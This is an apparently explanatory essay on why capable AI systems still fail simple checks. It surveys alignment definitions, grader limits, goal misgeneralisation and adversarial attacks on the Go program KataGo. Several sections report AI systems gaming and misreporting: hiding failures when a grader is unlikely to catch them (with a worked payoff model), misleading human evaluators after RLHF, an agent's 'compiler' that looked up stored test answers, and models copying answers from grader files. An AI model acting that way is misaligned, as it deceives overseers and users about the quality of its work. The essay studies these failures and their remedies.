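# The gap between capability and alignment: why AI systems that outperform people still fail simple checks

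## What are capability and alignment, and what is a gap between them?

OpenAI's AI models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof appeared in October 2026 with the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on the market, still gave wrong answers to some questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

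Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers describe such mismatches in terms of capability and alignment. Capability is how well a system can do a task when someone prompts, trains or otherwise induces it to do its best. Alignment is the degree to which the system uses that capability for what its developers and users intend. The capability gap is the distance between what a system can do at its best and what a task requires. A chess program that plays at a good amateur level has a capability gap if its job is to beat a grandmaster. The alignment gap is the distance between what a system can do for its user and what it does. A chatbot has an alignment gap if it could point out the hole in a business plan but praises the plan instead.

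Capability is hard to measure mainly because a system's ordinary output does not show what it can do at its best. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a measurable definition, under which a model has a capability if its average score across many questions and prompt wordings stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. A capability is latent if a better prompt, or an adjustment to the model's internal activity while it runs, can bring it out. It is absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. A latent capability counts as something the system can do even if no user has ever seen it. Training blurs the distinction somewhat, since a little training may draw out an existing ability and a lot can add a new one.

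Whether a model passes a test also depends on how much consistency the test demands. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four closely related questions. Given four tries at each question, or sixteen per family, GPT-6.2 Astra would get at least one try right in every family and all sixteen right in 92.4% of families. Kelly and colleagues treat the "at least once" figure as the ceiling of a model's capability and the "every time" figure as the floor of its reliability. One success in sixteen is a generous standard, especially when a question has only a few possible answers and a model may guess correctly. But it is closer to measuring the best a system can do than the "every time" figure, which mixes what a model can do with how regularly it does it.

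A system is narrowly superhuman if it is better than people at one kind of task but not at tasks in general. Programs that play the board game Go are the usual example. A simple check is a test that a user can apply without expert knowledge or the ability to do the task, such as asking the same question twice or looking at whether a file exists after the system has reported saving it.

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. The two can differ widely, as one family of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam* shows. Eighteen models made six attempts each at four versions of the same puzzle. They failed 11 of 324 attempts on three of the versions and 78 of 108 on the fourth. Their pooled success rate was about 79%, which doesn't match their rate on any of the four versions. On average,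 the best models do better than individual people on this exam. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try, while human testers without tools got 90.8% on the one question per family that they attempted. An average is a fair guide for a user who sends a system ordinary work, but a poor one for a user who must rely on every answer or who faces an opponent looking for inputs that make the system fail.

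### How a language model and a game program learn

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers set the weights in stages, outlined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

In the first stage, pre-training, developers collect an enormous quantity of text and train the model to predict how passages continue. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the real continuation more likely. After weeks or months, and billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in the same manner. Pre-training rewards only likeness to what people wrote, so the model scores as well for accurately imitating bad advice as for accurately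 imitating good advice.

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually train it on examples of the answers they want, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the answers, and typically a second model learns to predict their judgements and takes over the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks something definite, such as the result of a calculation or whether code passes its tests. No such program exists for hard-to-check tasks, such as writing a legal memo or a treatment plan, where a grader cannot reliably tell good work from work that looks good. Developers may also connect the finished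 model to tools such as a web browser and a computer's files, which makes it an agent, a system that carries out a job over many steps with little supervision.

A game program can learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind laboratory published in 2017, started from the rules and random play. For each position, its network proposed moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search procedure improved on the proposals by looking some moves ahead. The program played both sides until the rules decided a winner. The algorithm then adjusted the network's weights so that its proposals moved closer to the search's results and its forecasts of the winner improved, and the updated network played the next round of games. The grader is the rule that decides who has won, so the program gets no reward for a position that only looks won. The method is limited because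 the program practises only on positions that come up when it plays itself.

### Narrow and broad meanings of alignment

Researchers disagree about what "alignment" means, which affects whether a given error counts as an alignment failure. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. His model was a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, or miss a side effect because they don't know some fact about the world. For example, an assistant might buy apples because they believe the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Under Christiano's definition this assistant is aligned but mistaken, and learning about the oranges would make them more helpful without making them more aligned.

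The definition therefore doesn't cover competence or what the operator ought to want. It counts a system as misaligned if it works toward something other than what the operator wants, even if its behaviour has so far been faultless. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the name "intent alignment" and said the stereotypical bad case is a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition is still in use. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape a model's behaviour, adopts it almost word for word.

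The definition's weak point is the word "trying". Christiano conceded that nobody knew quite how to apply it to a machine learning system. The rule that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded fails for humans, because evolution selected them for reproduction and they mostly pursue other things. A reader also worried that the definition would make urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation, look less important by classing them as problems of "competence". Christiano agreed that a definition should not be used to rank research, but held that the problems were different enough to deserve separate names.

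At the other end, any unwanted behaviour counts as misalignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call this usage "Task Reliability" in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. A system is misaligned in this sense to the extent that its output falls short, in any respect, of the most competent output, so an invented citation, a wrong caption and a miscounted mug all qualify. Motives don't matter, and a system with hidden aims of its own would count as aligned for as long as it did all its work perfectly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a practical reason why research has shifted toward behaviour. Scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so much current work settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

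Under the broad usage, every gain in skill counts as a gain in alignment, so the capability gap becomes part of the alignment gap. Jha and colleagues show that this can hide real disagreements. They separate harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by competence directed at the wrong goals. Training a model to invent fewer facts clearly reduces harms from incompetence, but a researcher who worries about AI systems seizing control may be less pleased, because the same training makes a possibly misaligned system more capable.

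Alignment can be defined by how a system uses its capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this definition when it describes misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. That wording requires no theory of what a machine is trying to do, and it doesn't count a lack of ability as misalignment.

A model may miscount the mugs for different reasons. It may be unable to make out the mugs in the picture, however anyone asks. This is a failure of ability, which counts as misalignment in the broad usage but not under the other two definitions. Or it may be able to count them, and usually do so, but slip on some attempts without a pattern. This failure of consistency isn't misalignment under Christiano's definition, but the user still gets less than the model can do, so there is an alignment gap. Or the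 model may be able to count them but give the number the user seems to hope for, because agreeable answers earned high scores in training. This is a failure of aim, and it is misalignment under all three definitions. The wrong number may be the same in each case, so it takes further tests to tell which failure produced it.

### GPT-3 and health advice

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was an early and much-discussed example of this uncertainty. It was essentially a base model, which continued whatever text it received. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if someone used it for advice about an illness. Its training text contained a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and its responses to certain prompts suggested that it could use this material. Cotra thought it might be able to give better advice than a sick person would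 get by asking strangers on Reddit or Facebook. She therefore called it potentially "narrowly superhuman" at health advice, in the limited sense of being better than some people but not all.

GPT-3 produced a plausible continuation of the prompt, which for a question on an internet forum is the sort of answer that people on forums give. If the model had the better information but didn't give it, the shortfall was in alignment. Cotra offered the case as practice for a larger research programme on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

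One reader objected at the time that GPT-3 might not contain the better information in any usable form. It might contain something like a stock of medical facts, with a layer on top that reproduced the mistakes people make about them. Or it might contain only what people say about illness, with nothing to distinguish sound advice from folklore. In that case GPT-3 would lack the knowledge, so no prompt could bring out the good advice and someone would have to supply the truth from outside. The reader suspected that GPT-3 lay somewhere between these extremes but did not claim to know where. The reader also doubted the word "narrowly", because an argument from the breadth of the training text applies just as well to mechanics or chemistry as to medicine.

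Later models far surpass GPT-3 in medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can exceed physicians' diagnostic accuracy in some simulated settings. But these are different models with far more training, so their success doesn't settle the old dispute over how much capability GPT-3 had in 2021.

### The two gaps in numbers

Suppose a task requires a score of 90, and a system that can score 95 scores only 70. The capability gap is the required score minus the score the system can reach, or zero if the system can reach the required score. Here it is zero. The alignment gap is the score the system can reach minus the score it gets, which is 95 − 70 = 25. The user sees work that is 20 points short and might well wrongly conclude that the system isn't capable enough.

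Other figures give other combinations:

| Task needs | System can score | System delivers | Capability gap | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 70 | 0 | 25 |
| 90 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 90 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | 99 | 92 | 0 | 7 |
| 90 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |

A system that can score 80 and delivers 80 is doing as well as it can, and the task is too hard for it. A system that can score 80 but delivers 60 has both gaps, and closing the alignment gap alone would still leave its work 10 points short of passing. The system that delivers 92 passes, so its user has no reason to complain and probably doesn't know that it could have scored 7 points higher.

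Making the system more capable may not help the user. If its developers raise the score it can reach from 95 to 99 but it still delivers 70, the alignment gap grows from 25 to 29 and the user sees no difference.

The systems in the top and bottom rows of the table both score 70, so an observer can't tell them apart by their scores. More knowledge would help the system that can only score 70, but not the one that could already have scored 95. Cotra and her critic were arguing about which of these systems GPT-3 more closely resembled.

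## Why can training make a system abler without making it better aligned?

More training usually makes a system more capable, but it doesn't follow that the system will use the extra capability for its user. The usual argument for expecting capability and alignment to come apart has four premises:

1. Almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal, so greater ability doesn't guarantee a better goal.
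2. Training can favour one behaviour over another only if the grader can tell their results apart.
3. Many tasks are hard to check, so graders often reward work that only looks good.
4. People give more capable systems harder tasks, so the systems go on failing at some of them in ways that graders miss.

If all four premises hold, training can make a system more capable while still rewarding it for work that only looks successful. The alignment gap may then persist, though the premises don't imply that it will grow.

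### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Training can make a system abler without making it better aligned if intelligence and goals can vary independently, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have any amount of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

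The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent system could have a bad goal, but it doesn't give the probability that one will. Bostrom noted that it also doesn't imply that anyone could easily give such a system a goal of their choosing.

One objection comes from metaethics, the study of the nature of morality. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a good enough reasoner can discover them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. A superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, would then learn what is right and be moved to do it. Olle Häggström set out this argument in 2018, and its assumptions have respectable support. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism,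 the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate.

Leonard Dung (2024) replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that internalism is a claim about which judgements count as moral. Internalists can accept that a professor might write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by them. They only deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, but this would not make the machine any less dangerous.

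This reply defeats the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but a critic could still argue that it probably would be. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. If so, systems might learn morality as they become highly intelligent. Dung answers that a system could understand morality perfectly and still have no motive to change its goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar objection from biology, that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about animals, but AI developers choose what to reward, and their choices need not resemble an animal's needs.

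According to a comment on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, people could in principle build a machine with any pairing of intelligence and goal, but some pairings are much easier to build than others. The argument that training can improve ability without improving alignment needs only the modest reading of the orthogonality thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. How often capable systems end up with bad goals then depends on how people make them. Dung points out that developers can already train systems to excel at more or less any reward function, including the score in a video game. He leaves open whether a superintelligence's broad abilities could come from such an arbitrary reward.

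### What a grader can select for

In reinforcement learning, the score is the algorithm's only information about quality. If a sound report and a convincing but false one both score 8 out of 10, the algorithm strengthens the habits behind each equally. On a difficult task, there may also be many more convincing failures than real solutions, so a model that tries many answers will find the failures more often. Flattery and invented facts can also earn high scores.

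But equal scores don't by themselves push a model toward deception. The result then depends on other influences, such as habits from pre-training or from tasks that the grader could check. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examined whether models still reported their failures after reinforcement learning in which the task reward gave no credit for such reports. The behaviour was unstable and varied between repeated training runs, which is roughly what one would expect if the reward neither protected honest reporting nor consistently removed it.

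*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an experiment on models that are now old, directly supports the premise that graders often mistake good-looking work for good work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback led people to approve of the models' answers more often, but it did not necessarily make the answers more correct. Evaluators made more mistakes than before on question answering and programming tasks, and they accepted more wrong outputs as right. When models trained on a more accurate reward were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem.

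Better graders give less undeserved credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models graded answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of three other judges checked for undeserved credit. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as much of it as a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. But both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both passed answers that met only one of two required conditions.

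How much a developer can improve a grader also depends on why the task is hard to check. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues against treating all such tasks as one natural group, and a reader of the essay singled out those that are merely expensive to verify. A developer can pay for more checking of those tasks, but money helps less when experts disagree about what a good answer would be.

### When does it pay to hide a failure?

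Suppose a system solves a task with probability *s* and scores 1 when it does. If it fails, it can admit the failure and score 0, or hide the failure by handing in the work as finished. The grader catches a hidden failure with probability *q*, and the system then loses *k* points. If the grader misses it, the system scores 1.

A system that admits its failures earns *s* on average. One that hides them earns:

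*s* + (1 − *s*)[(1 − *q*) − *qk*]

Here (1 − *s*) is how often the system fails, and the square brackets contain the average score for a hidden failure.

| Chance of solving the task (*s*) | Chance of catching a hidden failure (*q*) | Penalty (*k*) | Hiding earns | Admitting earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
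| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Suppose a system succeeds at 60% of its tasks and gets one point for each task the grader marks as a success. If the grader catches half of all hidden failures and there is no penalty for being caught, the system averages 0.8 points per task by hiding its failures and 0.6 by admitting them. A one-point penalty removes this advantage, because a hidden failure is then equally likely to gain a point or lose one.

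With no penalty, raising the success rate to 90% shrinks the advantage from 0.2 to 0.05. The system has fewer failures to hide, but hiding each one still gains it half a point on average. The success rate doesn't appear inside the brackets, so greater ability can't change whether hiding failures gives an advantage unless the system stops failing altogether. Hiding gives an advantage whenever *k* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q*. Removing that advantage takes a penalty of 1 if the grader catches half of the hidden failures, and 9 if it catches one in ten.

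Such a large penalty also lowers the average reward for honest work if the grader sometimes flags that work by mistake. With a penalty of 9 and false alarms on 5% of real solutions, a real solution would earn only 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average.

The gains from ability also shrink if people respond to a better system by giving it harder work. Once its success rate falls back to 60%, the advantage of hiding returns to 0.2. If the harder work is also harder to check, and the grader catches only one failure in ten, the advantage rises to 0.36. The alignment researcher Jan Leike says in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress lets systems tackle harder tasks but doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate.

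*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in programming agents. Its 30 tasks ranged from a program of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Every model passed almost all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was smaller for stronger models. At the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

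Zhao and colleagues call this difference a measure of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. The difference probably also includes some failures that aren't reward hacking, since an agent may be unable to make the features work together. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" is a clearer case of reward hacking, because it stored the visible test inputs and looked up the answers.

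The calculation assumes that the system can tell when it has failed. It also assumes that admitting a failure earns nothing, which a developer can change. If an admission earned half a point, hiding a failure would have no advantage, even if there were no penalty and the grader caught only half of the failures. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies a related idea by changing the reward so that a model learns to fall back instead of making an error when success is unlikely, without anyone labelling which problems are too hard. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve this behaviour as well as task performance.

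### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also learn the wrong thing when every reward it receives is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

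The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, so the agent could not learn from them which was intended, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This kind of failure, in which a system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong target, is called goal misgeneralisation. If the agent had run into the enemies instead, it would have been a failure of ability.

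The researchers made the wall behind the coin passable to check that the agent was heading right rather than toward the wall. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape. In a third game, agents earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The agents trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all, including those they had no use for.

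Whether such a program has a goal is partly a matter of interpretation. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares how well the program's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for a program that went to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

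Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5% of the time. But another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without being told its rewards, learned to go back for the coin.

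These remedies are easiest to apply when designers know which two goals their training might confuse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) mathematically describes the dangerous case, in which situations that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute are very rare in training and very common in use. It is easy to see that a coin is always on the right, but much harder to list everything that happened to accompany good work in a language model's training.

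Extra skill may make this failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. A better model of the world helps the agent avoid mistakes, but it also makes the agent more efficient at pursuing the wrong thing if its model of what is worth achieving is biased. Researchers disagree about whether skills generally carry over to new situations better than aims do.

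### Misspecified rewards

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which did badly by the measure its designers had written, a system with a misspecified reward does well by that measure but still produces a bad outcome. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as agents with such rewards become more capable. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a convenient stand-in for what the designers want, and scored them on a "true" reward that stood for the real objective. They built nine faulty proxies across four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

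Larger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows every car to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If the waiting car never moves and the others continue at 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the waiting driver never arrives. The smaller agents did better for that driver because they had not found the higher-scoring policy.

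In Riverraid, by contrast, both the training reward and the true reward rose with agent size. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start.

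The researchers chose proxies that were wrong in some way, so five cases in nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. They also chose what counted as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced patients' medical risk, which counted as a loss only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. The experiments do show that a proxy can look sound and still fail. In most cases the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even after training, so a designer who checked that they usually rose together could have missed the problem.

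Later studies with language models found the same basic failure but differ on the effect of model size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid games and found that training on the visible reward reliably raised it, while hidden safety performance did not improve and sometimes fell. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, much like the sudden changes in the traffic simulation. But in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, larger models hacked less. The lowest hacking rate was 11.9%, for the largest model with the better reward and clean data. With a worse reward, the reward signal pointed the wrong way on average at every size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists earlier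 results in both directions and draws no conclusion about the most advanced models.

The kind of training also seems to matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share their pre-training, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning. Because all of their post-training differs, reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took more on harder versions. Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut shortcuts by 88% without reducing the models' success.

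## How can an amateur beat a superhuman Go program?

An amateur can beat a top Go program by steering the game into a kind of position that the program misjudges. The best-documented case is KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019. It became the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and in ordinary games it plays better than human professionals. But when its stones form a ring, it often leaves them undefended until its opponent is about to capture them.

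In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a weakness in the Go program KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary won almost every game, though it plays Go about as well as a novice.

### Liberties, capture and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

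A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so the opponent needs four stones to capture it. A large group usually has many more. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces normally can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to take its last liberty. Players call a group dead if it can't avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

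Most groups branch out like a tree. Occasionally a group loops around and joins itself, usually with some enemy stones inside. The opponent can capture this ring like any other group, by filling its liberties inside and outside the loop. People have no special difficulty with rings because they count the liberties and defend if the number gets low.

### One game, from the opening to the capture

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo played Black and the adversary played White. KataGo used 1,600 search steps per move, where a step is roughly one position it examines while looking ahead. The researchers estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than 128 steps per move.

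The adversary, playing White, opened badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage. On move 20 White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere White mostly played close to the edges, leaving the centre to Black. The researchers suspect that this helped White later, because KataGo was strong enough in the centre to ignore White's moves there.

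At move 74 White started to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it led KataGo into building a group that looped around and connected to itself, and gradually surrounded that group from outside. At any time before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the group and won by a huge margin. Any human of KataGo's usual strength would have found the saving moves easily, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them, but KataGo played elsewhere. White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not make up the loss.

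In games like this one, KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary predicts the result with less confidence, and its estimates change much more slowly.

### How the adversary learned the trick

The adversary was trained much like KataGo. The main difference was that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose weights did not change, rather than against itself. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it began with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights, and in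 a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary this process produced used a simpler trick. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. Under the computer rules KataGo used, those stones cancelled KataGo's points for the surrounding area, so the adversary won. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Critics could fairly call this a quirk of the scoring rules. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

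A new adversary, trained against the patched program, then learned to capture rings of stones. Its training took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
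| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million steps take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. A Go expert on the team picked out ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 steps, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had adapted to deeper search too. In its wins against KataGo at ten million steps, the capture came about 8.4 moves on average after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games against a shallower search. Finally, the researchers gave KataGo a billion steps for each of five lost positions from games at a million steps, and it chose a losing move every time.

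The adversary is otherwise very weak at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and by 65.5 with the other. In public games on the Go server KGS, it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games. It was at a slight disadvantage in these games because it planned as if every human opponent were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

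The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger. Strength may even have made KataGo easier to trap. As the adversary trained longer, it won less often against one early, weak version of KataGo. The researchers guess that this version, like a human beginner, made many needless defensive moves, some of which happened to save its ring of stones.

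### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned to use the adversary's method by studying its games. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a program built on KataGo but unconnected to the research team, which was then the strongest program on KGS. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he played these games without further help from a computer. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search steps per move.

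The amateur places a small group where the program is likely to surround it, waits for the surrounding stones to join into a ring, and encloses the ring from outside. He must then make the capture certain before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he needs to hold enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to win him the game.

Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and then nine extra stones, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many gaps, and the program could easily have saved its ring of stones or captured important white stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the ring.

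A person can learn the trick, which shows that the adversary had not merely memorised a sequence of moves that happened to upset one network. Other players have since used rings to beat several strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo without further training.

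### Three attempts at a repair

Go programmers had fixed odd weaknesses before. Go programs have trouble with ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn in their first lessons, and KataGo handles them because Wu added separate code to calculate how they play out. That works for a weakness a programmer knows about and can describe exactly, but the weakness with rings turned out to be harder to fix.

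Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Go seemed a promising place to try them because the programs are, on average, far stronger than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and a person can explain the danger to a novice in a few sentences.

The first defence was to train KataGo on ring positions. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings that he had chosen by hand, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers retrained that adversary against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variant of its old strategy. The retraining used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

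More search still gave some protection. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, reports that one attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, and 27% at 65,536 steps. Wu then added positions from this attacker's games to KataGo's training. The researchers trained another attacker, which built larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

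Another attack on the December 2023 network did not involve rings. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then needed to take one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, so KataGo couldn't recapture, and a dead group came back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 steps, though it worked less well against deep search. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

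For the second defence, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or used up its budget. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself. By the end, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary in nearly all games with a modest amount of search. But the ninth adversary, trained with 26% as much computing power, still beat it 90% of the time, and won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search.

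The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 steps of search but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds had made KataGo much harder to beat when it searched deeply, which the 81% figure doesn't show.

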